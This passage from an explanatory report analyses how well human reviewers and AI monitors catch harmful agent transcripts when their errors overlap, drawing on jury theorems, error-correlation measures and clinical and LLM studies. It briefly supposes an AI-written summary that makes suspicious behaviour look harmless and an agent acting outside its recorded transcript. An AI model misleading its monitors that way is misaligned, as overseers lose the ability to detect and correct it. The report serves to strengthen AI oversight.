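majority's accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3φ)

Because of the last factor, the majority does better than a single voter when φ is below one third and worse when φ is above one third, whatever the voters' skill. With p at 0.55 and φ at 0.4, the majority of three voters is right 54.5% of the time, slightly less often than one voter. Adding two more voters with the same correlation lowers the figure to 52.0%.

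Surprisingly, a majority can be less accurate than each of its members. In this example, the three members are all right in 33% of cases and all wrong in 22%. In the rest they split two to one, and the lone dissenter is right slightly more often (23% of all cases) than the majority (21.5%).

This pattern comes partly from the model. Kaniovski and Zaigraev set every correlation beyond the pairwise ones to zero, which fixes how often each split occurs. But votes can split differently and still have the same pairwise correlation. Suppose all three voters copy a single judgment in 40% of cases and judge independently in the other 60%. Every pair still has a correlation of 0.4, but the majority is right 56.5% of the time, which is better than one voter. Their extended formula, which adds a correlation among all three votes, gives the same figure. So an organisation can't tell from a measured φ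 of 0.4 alone whether a panel of three will do better than one reviewer.

### Reviewers who share one summary

Voters who are kept apart can still share causes of error. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat. Shared evidence makes everyone more likely to be right if it is good, or wrong if it is misleading.

One way to recover independence is to look only at cases where all these shared causes are the same, so that any remaining errors are each voter's own. But Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* points out that Condorcet's other assumption then fails. Some sets of circumstances are misleading, such as an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage, and in those cases most voters are wrong. This makes it very hard to justify both assumptions at once.

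Their own theorem makes weaker assumptions, namely that voters judge independently once the shared causes are fixed, and that circumstances which help them are at least as common as circumstances which mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are then still more accurate, but their accuracy usually approaches a limit below 100%. That limit equals the share of cases where the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share where they favour neither side.

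Dietrich and List derive a similar cap for jurors who all see the same body of evidence, where the truth affects the votes only through that evidence. As the jury grows, its majority verdict approaches the one an ideal reader of the evidence would give, so its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. This holds even if some jurors notice only part of the evidence, because all their information comes from the same body of evidence.

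Reviewers who all read one AI-written summary are in the same position. Suppose the summary conveys the suspicious behaviour in 90% of target cases and makes the other 10% look harmless. Suppose also that each reviewer interprets the summary correctly 80% of the time. A single reviewer then flags 74% of target cases, which is 80% of the first group plus the 20% of the second group where the reviewer misreads the summary. The table compares a majority of such reviewers with a majority of equally good reviewers whose errors are fully independent.

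| Number of reviewers | Same summary | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 82% | 83% |
| 11 | 89% | 96% |
| No limit | 90% | 100% |

Three reviewers lose very little by sharing a summary. Eleven lose 7 points, and nearly all the cases they still miss are ones the summary made look harmless. One reviewer catches 20% of those cases, but eleven catch only about 1% because the majority overrules the few who had doubts. Their near-unanimity would also look reassuring to a manager.

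Giving reviewers better evidence can raise the 90% cap, which reading the same summary more carefully can't do. Some reviewers could read the full transcript, or a summary from a different model, which might include what the first summary left out. Full transcripts also have a cap, since an agent might do something that its transcript doesn't record, but that cap is presumably higher.

A shared verdict can do more damage than a shared summary. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter first forms an independent judgment, then copies an opinion leader with probability f. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and judging correctly, which has probability (1 − f)p. A large majority can correct the leader only if this exceeds one half, or

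f < 1 − 1/(2p)

The leader could be an AI whose verdict every reviewer sees. If each reviewer would be right 70% of the time alone but copies the AI in more than 29% of cases, a large panel repeats the AI's mistakes and is no more accurate than the AI.

### Following whoever is more confident

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for breaking ties between two reviewers by their confidence is always safe. The most obvious such rule is to follow the reviewer whose estimate is further from 50%. If the human puts the chance that a transcript is harmful at 40% and the AI puts it at 80%, that means following the AI.

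The theorem applies when both reviewers are calibrated, so that 80% of the cases a reviewer gives an 80% chance of being a target really are targets. The combining rule returns yes or no based only on the stated probabilities, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. The theorem shows that any such rule either follows the same reviewer essentially every time or, on some possible set of cases, is less accurate than the worse reviewer. The one exception is that the rule can safely follow a reviewer who is completely certain.

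A small example, built with the method of their proof, shows how this can happen. Here are 17 cases, with the probability each reviewer gives of a case being a target:

| Number of cases | Truth | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Harmless | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Target | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Target | 100% | 80% |

The human can't tell the first row from the second, and 2 of those 5 cases are targets, so the human's 40% is correct. The AI can't tell the first row from the third, and 12 of those 15 cases are targets, so the AI's 80% is also correct. If we add 17 more cases with the human's and the AI's columns swapped, each reviewer is right in 29 of the 34 cases when they flag whatever they consider more likely than not to be a target. Following the more confident reviewer and averaging the two probabilities both get only 28 right, because both methods flag all six harmless cases.

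Each reviewer's 80% is accurate across all the cases where they say it, but when one reviewer says 80% and the other says 40%, the case is always harmless. Anyone with records of both reviewers' probabilities and the true outcomes would notice this, and a rule that did not flag that combination would be right in all 34 cases.

The theorem shows that each rule can fail in the worst case, not that failures are common. The set of cases that defeats a rule may look nothing like an organisation's real cases. Still, Peng and colleagues draw a useful lesson for tools that show people an AI's probability and leave them to combine it with their own judgment. Even someone with no cognitive biases and a perfectly calibrated AI would not have enough information to know when to defer to it.

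The theorem assumes that a method always returns the same answer for the same probabilities, so it doesn't cover the coin toss, which is never less accurate than the worse reviewer or more accurate than the better one. It also doesn't cover success measured by squared error, where a plain average of the probabilities always does at least as well as the worse reviewer. Peng and colleagues leave the question open for most other measures.

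The exception for certainty suggests a division of labour in which one reviewer decides every case and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The exception requires real certainty, so being right 95% of the time when claiming to be sure is not enough. People who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so an organisation would have to check how often overrides are correct before relying on them.

Independent errors also allow guarantees, as in Condorcet's theorem, but Peng and colleagues note that nobody can generally ensure that a person and an algorithm err independently. They see more promise in learning from data how the two behave together, including which tends to be right when they disagree. This requires cases that both have judged and whose true answers are known.

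## How is the overlap of human and AI mistakes measured, and how large is it?

An organisation can run a paired test to find out whether its reviewers and its AI monitor make the same mistakes. Both judge the same cases, whose correct answers the organisation already knows, and neither sees the other's verdicts. If the reviewers saw the AI's verdicts first, they would copy some of its mistakes, and the test would measure the AI's influence as well as the overlap.

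Suppose that 100 of the test cases are targets:

| | Human finds | Human misses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| AI misses | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Rearranging the earlier formula for how often both miss a case, with miss rates m₁ and m₂, gives the error correlation:

φ = (share both miss − m₁m₂) / √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here both miss 10% of the cases, while independent errors would give 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. So φ is 0.04/0.183, or 0.22.

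φ cannot reach 1 when the two error rates differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give a formula for its maximum in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. In this example the maximum is 0.76, which φ would reach if the human missed all 20 cases that the AI misses. They also suggest a more direct measure, the share of the better reviewer's errors that the other reviewer exposes by disagreeing. That share is 50% here, because the human finds 10 of the AI's 20 misses.

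Researchers who compare people with image classifiers often use error consistency, a measure closely related to φ that comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It takes the share of cases where both are right or both are wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest excess possible. For the table this is (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.21. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency as a rate of copying. For two equally accurate reviewers, a value of 0.21 is what you would see if one copied 21% of the other's answers and judged the rest independently.

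### What φ can hide

φ is usually smaller than the score correlation, ρ, that produces it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes the link with a simple model. Each reviewer has a hidden score that mixes a shared component with private noise, and makes an error when the score crosses a threshold. Recording only right or wrong throws away how near the score was to the threshold, and part of the correlation goes with it. If ρ is 0.5, φ is 0.33 when both reviewers are wrong half the time, 0.29 when both are wrong 20% of the time, and 0.12 when both are wrong 1% of the time.

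In the table, a φ of 0.22 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.38. The Gaussian formula's limit of d₂/d₁ applies to ρ, so comparing φ with that limit overestimates what the human adds. Guo and colleagues mix the two scales by defining their correlation from right-or-wrong outcomes and then using it in weights derived for correlated scores.

Misses and false alarms also need separate tables, because pooling them can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of target cases and flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the test cases are targets, the pooled φ is 0.22, because both reviewers make most of their errors on targets. If one of them instead missed 10% of targets and flagged 30% of harmless cases, the pooled φ would be −0.12.

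Differences in threshold this large do occur. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones of the kind people submit in consumer disputes. People misjudged about 35% of the real photographs and about 35% of the fakes. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed between 42% and 68% of the fakes. For these models, φ is undefined on the real photographs because they made no errors to correlate.

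Differences in difficulty between items also make human and AI errors correlate, even when the reviewers reason in completely different ways. The fakes in this experiment came from six image generators. People caught 93% of the fakes from the easiest generator and 49% from the hardest, while the model Gemini 3 Flash caught 100% and 14%, respectively. If human and AI errors were completely independent within each generator, φ across all the fakes would still be about 0.23 for this model and as high as 0.29 for the others. Tan and colleagues describe human and AI errors as largely uncorrelated, but a φ of that size could come entirely from the choice of generators.

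Human and AI errors can be correlated because some cases are hard for both. This correlation reduces the benefit of combining them as much as correlation from any other source, but its size depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, so φ measured on one mix may not hold for another.

Wrong labels have a similar effect, because two reviewers who are both right then both count as wrong. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, and 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured φ is 0.25. That error rate is realistic. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, though removing the suspect items there changed the models' shared error only slightly.

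### Counting the cases that neither finds

In ordinary monitoring, nobody knows how many target cases there are, so the number that both the human and the AI miss is also unknown. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, offers a way to estimate it. Ecologists catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

A capture-recapture estimate treats the 80 target cases the AI finds as the first catch. The human finds 60 of them, or 75%. If the human also finds 75% of all target cases, the 70 cases the human finds imply a total of 70/0.75, or about 93. The AI and the human together find 90, so an estimated 3 or so remain.

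But 10 cases remain that neither the AI nor the human found. The human finds 75% of the cases that the AI found and only 50% of those it missed, so their errors are positively correlated. Positive correlation makes capture-recapture underestimate the number of cases that both missed. The method also can't measure φ, because it assumes that φ is zero.

The blank cell also distorts the other figures. Organisations usually investigate only flagged cases, which causes verification bias. If investigators check the 90 cases that either the human or the AI flagged, the AI seems to detect 89% of targets and the human 78%, and φ comes out at −0.19 because the table excludes every case that both missed. If they check only the cases the human flagged, the human appears to detect 100% of targets. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with transcripts that employees had flagged has this second problem.

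Checking a random sample of unflagged cases would remove the bias, but it takes a lot of reading when targets are rare. The monitor in the first section missed 20 harmful transcripts among the 9,425 it did not flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 470 on average to find one.

Planting test cases, such as synthetic attacks, among the real ones takes less work. Whoever plants them knows the right answers and can fill in all four cells. But planted cases may not resemble real ones. A test using only the image generator whose output was easiest to detect would have put the public's detection rate at 93%. It is therefore better to plant several kinds of attack and report the results for each.

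Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without labels. They show two language models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers detected 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. An organisation might try something similar by asking its monitor and its reviewers whether a transcript is safe and, on a separate occasion, whether it is harmful.

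### How many target cases are enough?

McNemar's test compares two detectors on the same cases, and uses only the cases where exactly one of them is right. In the table, the AI alone found 20 cases and the human alone found 10. The test statistic is (20 − 10)²/(20 + 10), or 3.3. This is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, so the AI's ten-point lead over 100 target cases could be due to chance.

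The same test can compare a human-AI pair with the AI alone, once both have the same false-alarm rate. Let δ be the true gain in detection rate and p the share of target cases that only one of the two arrangements catches. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a test needs about this many target cases:

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − δ²))² / δ²

| True gain (δ) | Caught by only one arrangement (p) | Target cases needed |
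|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16% | 120 |
| 4 points | 10% | 490 |
| 4 points | 20% | 980 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,960 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. At a base rate of 1%, finding 490 natural targets would require establishing the truth about some 49,000 cases, which is another reason to plant targets. The paired design still needs far fewer targets than an unpaired one. If the human-AI pair and the AI alone judged separate sets of cases, detecting a rise from 80% to 84% would take about 1,450 targets in each set.

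Estimates of φ are just as noisy. With the 100 targets in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the reviewer could be very useful or nearly redundant. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases.

### People and image classifiers

The best-known measurements of human-AI overlap come from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs of everyday things, such as bears, boats and ovens, at four levels of noise. They had 145 people sort the pictures into 16 categories and rate their confidence. Five image classifiers, trained to varying degrees on the distorted pictures, did the same task.

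The correlation (ρ) between a human's and a classifier's scores, estimated from answers and confidence, was about 0.4. It was about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. In a yes-or-no task where everyone is wrong 20% of the time, these correlations would correspond to a φ of roughly 0.23 for a human and a classifier, and 0.46 for two humans.

Steyvers and colleagues combined each person's answer with a classifier's, using a statistical model that accounted for the correlation between the two. With all the available information, the human-classifier pairs were right 93.3% of the time at the lowest noise level and 74.8% at the highest. Accuracy fell to 89.5% and 63.6% when the model had only the two answers, without information about confidence or which categories each tended to confuse. At the highest noise level, leaving out the classifier's confidence lowered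 accuracy by 4.7 points, while leaving out the person's lowered it by 1.0.

They counted a human and a classifier together as a success only if they beat both a pair of humans and a pair of classifiers, which is the right comparison for someone deciding what kind of second reviewer to add. Mixed pairs passed only when the human and classifier were about equally good. With their correlations for this comparison (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for humans and 0.71 for classifiers), their formula implies that the classifier's skill, on a scale much like d′, must be between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the human's. If human and classifier errors were uncorrelated, the range would widen to 0.5 to 2.4. Synergy, which only requires a pair to beat its better member, is much easier to achieve. At a correlation of 0.33, a weaker partner can contribute as long as its d′ is more than a third of the stronger one's.

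Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) reused these pictures in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, with a simpler method of combining answers. At the highest noise level, where most classifiers beat people, adding a person to one or two classifiers always raised accuracy. Unlike Steyvers and colleagues, they found that ignoring confidence did not hurt performance on this task.

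They also tested a harder judgment, in which neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, saw two versions of a research abstract and picked the one with the real results. The models were slightly more accurate than the people and found different items difficult. Adding a human again helped every team, and a human and a model together beat two models. This time, though, teams that included a human no longer had a reliable advantage when confidence was left out.

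Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models available because a human might have nothing to add to a far better one. Their results therefore apply to humans and models of similar ability. The AI systems in both experiments are also now old.

### Language models that fail together

A second language model costs far less than a human reviewer, so it matters whether the second model would make different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate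 models, even when they came from different companies.

That 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is not the same as φ. In a yes-or-no task there is only one wrong answer, so this measure would be 100% for every pair of models.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared. The researchers checked whether hard questions explained this trend and found that similarity was only slightly higher on them.

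Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ itself. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average φ between them was 0.39. A standard formula converts this to a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On another dataset, the majority vote was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the best member.

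To see how much of this came from difficulty, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which human annotators had disagreed to a similar extent. The average φ fell to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of it. The shuffle would not account for items that are hard for models but not for people.

Human annotators were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset. That comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 annotators chose. A reading that most annotators share is therefore always scored as correct, and if the models share a different but defensible reading, it counts as a shared error.

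*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast in forecasting. The errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. As with Byun and Wilder's 0.963, part of such a correlation can come from events that no forecaster could have predicted.

Choosing a second model from another developer reduces shared mistakes only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models on false claims only, to avoid mixing misses with false alarms. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between the models' mistakes (φ) was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it didn't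 fall.

By the formula for joint errors, only about half of them came from correlation. The rest would have occurred even if the errors had been independent, at the same error rates. Making the individual judgments more accurate helped more. Using probes instead of the models' written answers cut joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the probes' errors were at least as correlated.

### Radiologists and AI on the same mammograms

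*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) includes far more target cases than any of these experiments. The researchers ran a commercial AI system on 249,402 past screenings from one Danish region and compared it with the first of the two radiologists who had read each mammogram. The women had 2,033 breast cancers, of which screening detected 1,475. The other 558 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after the programme had cleared the woman but before her next screening.

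The AI's threshold was set in two ways, once to match the first readers' false-alarm rate and once to match their detection rate:

| Cancers flagged by | Found at screening | Interval | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 1,252 | 39 | 1,291 |
| AI, same false-alarm rate | 1,156 | 117 | 1,273 |
| AI, same detection rate | 1,166 | 126 | 1,292 |

The AI and the radiologists performed about equally well overall, but the AI flagged three times as many interval cancers and fewer of the cancers found at screening. Some of this difference comes from how the groups are defined. A cancer counts as found at screening only if the radiologists recalled the woman and the follow-up examination confirmed it. Interval cancers are, almost by definition, the ones radiologists missed, so the AI had almost no room to do worse than the radiologists on them.

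Verification bias also puts the AI at a disadvantage. If it flagged a woman whom the radiologists cleared, nobody examined her further, and a cancer might have gone unrecorded. To reduce this problem, Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening or up to seven years later. With these included, the AI detected 35% to 36% of the total and the first readers 31.5%. But some of the cancers found later can't have been visible, or even present, at the original screening.

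Even without the later cancers, the AI and the first reader found noticeably different cancers. They disagreed on 23% of the 2,033. With the AI set to the same false-alarm rate as the radiologists, that works out to about 1,050 cancers flagged by both, 225 by the AI alone, 245 by the first reader alone, and 515 by neither. Capture-recapture would have predicted that both missed about 50, a tenth of the real number.

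These counts give a φ of about 0.5 for misses. That is higher than the 0.41 measured between human raters and models on safety tasks, but it includes tumours that no reader could have seen. Even if AI and radiologist errors were independent within both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, combining the two groups would give a φ of about 0.38.

A φ of 0.5 at these miss rates corresponds to a ρ of about 0.72, so combining the two radiologists' readings could still improve detection. If they had given scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the best combination of those scores would have detected an estimated 69% of the cancers at the same false-alarm rate, based on the Gaussian formula, up from 63% for either radiologist alone. This assumes that the two radiologists' scores are as strongly correlated for healthy women as for women with cancer. The gain would be larger if the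 correlation were weaker for healthy women.

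## Why can seeing the AI's verdict make a reviewer less useful?

In sequential review, the human sees the AI's verdict before reporting and may drop a correct judgment because the AI disagrees. Something the human spotted and the AI missed can then go unreported. This can't happen in independent review, where the human reports without seeing the verdict. Seeing the verdict may also lead the human to drop a wrong judgment, so the effect on accuracy depends on which judgments change.

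### Which disagreements does the human give up?

Suppose a human and an AI monitor make yes-or-no judgments about the same cases. Both are right on 50% of them, only the AI on 15%, only the human on 13%, and neither on the other 22%. Alone, the AI is right 65% of the time and the human 63%.

The human now sees the AI's verdict and makes the final decision. When the two agree, the human keeps the shared answer. When they disagree, the human sometimes switches to the AI's answer. If s is the share of disagreements on which the human switches when the AI is right, and t is the share when the AI is wrong, then

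final accuracy = 50% + s × 15% + (1 − t) × 13%

A human who switches to the AI's verdict in 80% of the disagreements where the AI is right, and in 50% of those where it is wrong, reaches 50 + 12 + 6.5 = 68.5%, which is 3.5 points better than the AI alone. A human who switches in 60% of disagreements regardless of who is right reaches 50 + 9 + 5.2 = 64.2%, which is better than working unaided but worse than the AI alone.

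Changing that 60% to some other figure wouldn't produce synergy, and neither would settling disagreements by coin toss. If the human switches equally often in both kinds of disagreement, accuracy stays between 63% and 65%. To do better, the human has to tell the two kinds apart.

This makes it harder to define "trusting the AI too much." The human who switches 60% of the time accepts wrong advice in 7.8% of cases and rejects correct advice in 6%. Those error rates suggest that over-reliance is the bigger problem, yet this person would do better by always following the AI.

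Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. If the evidence were good enough to settle every disagreement, the best accuracy in this example would be 78%. Someone who had to follow the AI in exactly 60% of disagreements could reach 76.2% by choosing the right ones. The indiscriminate switcher therefore loses 1.8 percentage points to reliance and 12 to discrimination, so advice to trust the AI a little less would barely help.

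### The condition for beating both

Campagner and colleagues generalize this into a two-part condition. Human Correction means that when the human overrules the AI, the human is right more often than not. Algorithmic Correction means that when the human gives way to the AI, the AI is right more often than not. They prove that if the human never changes a verdict that both agree on, synergy occurs exactly when both parts hold.

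The proof uses the same counting as the hotel and bird examples. The final decision differs from the AI's verdict only where the human overrules it, so the pair beats the AI if and only if correct overrulings outnumber mistaken ones. Likewise, the pair beats the human alone if and only if the human's correct switches outnumber the mistaken ones.

In the 68.5% example, the human overrules the AI correctly in 6.5% of cases and mistakenly in 3%, and switches to the AI's verdict correctly in 12% and mistakenly in 6.5%. Both parts hold because correct decisions outnumber mistaken ones in each. If the human instead switches in 60% of disagreements regardless of who is right, correct overrulings fall to 5.2% of cases and mistaken ones rise to 6%, so Human Correction fails.

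If the AI is more accurate than the human, an organisation only needs to check for Human Correction, because a pair that beats the AI must also beat the human. It can do this by recording the human's first judgment, the AI's verdict, the final decision and, once it is known, the correct answer.

People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share, and Campagner and colleagues give a version of the condition that allows for this. In that version, correct overrulings must outnumber mistaken overrulings, and correct switches must outnumber mistaken switches, each by enough to make up for any net loss from abandoning shared answers.

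### Seven sets of clinical decisions

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The switching rates in the last two columns are calculated from their published counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Switched when only the AI was right | Switched when only the clinician was right |
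|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |

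The last three studies show synergy. In the first four, Human Correction failed, although Algorithmic Correction held in all seven.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the four failures happened because clinicians mostly stuck to their first answer, even though the AI was usually the better judge. They instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. But in those four studies, clinicians kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one 1,339 times, and gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 169 times. In the bleeding study, clinicians who overruled the AI were right only 39% of the time. Clinicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since in every study they switched more often when the AI was right.

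It is hard to say how far this pattern extends. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and slightly less accurate in all three successes, so relative accuracy might explain the different results. All four failures and the colitis study used a simulated AI, with mistakes that researchers chose. Those mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Only the X-ray and colorectal studies used a real AI, and the X-ray study, which had the largest gain, covered just 12 images.

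The clinicians also always judged first, which guarantees that they have their own opinion but may make them reluctant to change it. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict before reading the case may never form a separate opinion. In the switching model, the 13% of cases that only the human gets right would then shrink. If the reviewer skims whatever the AI has cleared and that share falls to 8%, the same switching rates of 80% and 50% give 66% instead of 68.5%. Better judgment about disagreements can't recover the lost cases, because the reviewer no longer disagrees with the AI about them.

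### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can also mistake the monitor's verdict for independent evidence, an error called correlation neglect. If the same alarming phrase worried the reviewer and triggered the monitor, the monitor's flag adds little, but the reviewer may take it as strong confirmation.

The mistake can be very large when target cases are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one result is available and it is positive, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

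But if their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.4, the chance of disease when both are positive is only 12%, by the joint-error formula from earlier. Agreement would still be worth acting on, but about seven in eight of these patients would be healthy. A doctor who assumed independence would expect only about one in six to be healthy.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2013), the economists Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people make this mistake when they have everything they need to avoid it. Participants, mostly students, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers produced independent, noisy estimates. One group saw all four numbers, for instance 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75.

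The other group saw the first computer's 12 and three reports of 10.5, 11 and 6, each of which averaged that 12 with one of the other numbers. The instructions explained the averaging, so participants could work out the other numbers. A report of 10.5, for example, must be the average of 12 and 9. Averaging the four numbers on the screen gives 9.88, which is too high because it counts the 12 repeatedly.

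The median answer was 7.95 in the group that saw the original numbers and 9.2 in the group that saw the reports. The answers differed in the predicted direction in all ten rounds, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Tripling the maximum payment made people spend longer on the task but did not improve their answers.

Enke and Zimmermann found a similar effect when participants predicted German economic growth after reading real news. Some read only about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Others also read about a 1.3% forecast by one of those institutes, whose information was already part of the joint forecast. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the article on the joint forecast named the participating institutes.

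The published version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), concludes that many people have the skills to solve the problem but fail to notice it or think it through. On a scale where 0 is correct reasoning and 1 is complete neglect of the correlation, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for the container task and 0 for a simpler version. The 0.68 fell to 0.09 when they added a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries were doing. In another version, the intermediaries multiplied the numbers by 1.5 instead of averaging them, and nearly everyone corrected for the multiplication.

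That is encouraging, since a reminder is easy to add to a review tool. But these participants knew exactly how their sources overlapped. Reviewers usually don't know which parts of the transcript the monitor's verdict is based on, so a reminder would probably help them less unless the tool also showed those parts.

### When does overlap make advice harmful?

Amin and colleagues work out when double-counting outweighs the benefit of the AI's information. In their model, the human and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity using some of the clues from a common pool, and every clue is equally informative. The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If the AI has ten clues and the human has seven of them, λ is 0.7.

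Overlap is closely related to the score correlation, ρ. When the human is weaker than the AI, the human's score adds nothing at ρ = d₂/d₁. The correlation reaches this value exactly when the AI has every clue the human has.

For squared error and some related measures, Amin and colleagues prove that

benefit of seeing the AI's output = value the AI adds − cost of misusing it

The value the AI adds is how much it would reduce the error of an ideal reviewer who combined all the evidence perfectly. When error is measured as squared error, misuse adds an error equal to the average squared distance between the ideal reviewer's estimate and the real reviewer's.

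They then consider a reviewer who knows how good each source is but ignores the overlap. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the precision of the human's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, where precision means one divided by the variance. If T is the sum of all three, the expected squared errors are

human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

human who sees the AI's output and ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

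With τ₀ and τ_H equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.7, a weak AI with a precision of 0.4 makes T equal to 2.4, so the reviewer's error is 0.417 + 0.097, or 0.514. Without the AI it would have been 0.500. The AI's information lowered the error by 0.011, but misusing it raised the error by 0.025. The table adds two stronger AIs and, in the last column, a reviewer who allows for the overlap correctly.

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human ignoring overlap | Human allowing for overlap |
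|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.466 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

When the AI is weak, a human who ignores the overlap does best working alone. With the middle AI, the pair does better than either alone, but the strongest AI does better without the human. Amin and colleagues find this sequence whenever overlap is moderate (between 0.5 and 0.75 in this example).

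When overlap is below 0.5, most of the AI's clues are new to the human, so even a weak AI helps, and the pair does best until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. When overlap is above 0.75, whichever of the two is more accurate should decide alone.

A weak AI does limited harm. In the example, it raises the human's error by about 3%, and the formulas imply that the increase can never exceed 12.5%, even if the human already has all of the AI's clues. Double-counting may help explain an experiment, cited by Amin and colleagues, in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse, but in this model it can't make accuracy collapse. Double-counting matters more with a strong AI. In the table's last row, a human who allowed for the overlap would slightly improve on the AI, while one who ignores it makes the error 8% larger.

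Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option. The second condition matters because, in this model, a human who accounts for the overlap never does worse than the AI.

### How much do people discount the AI?

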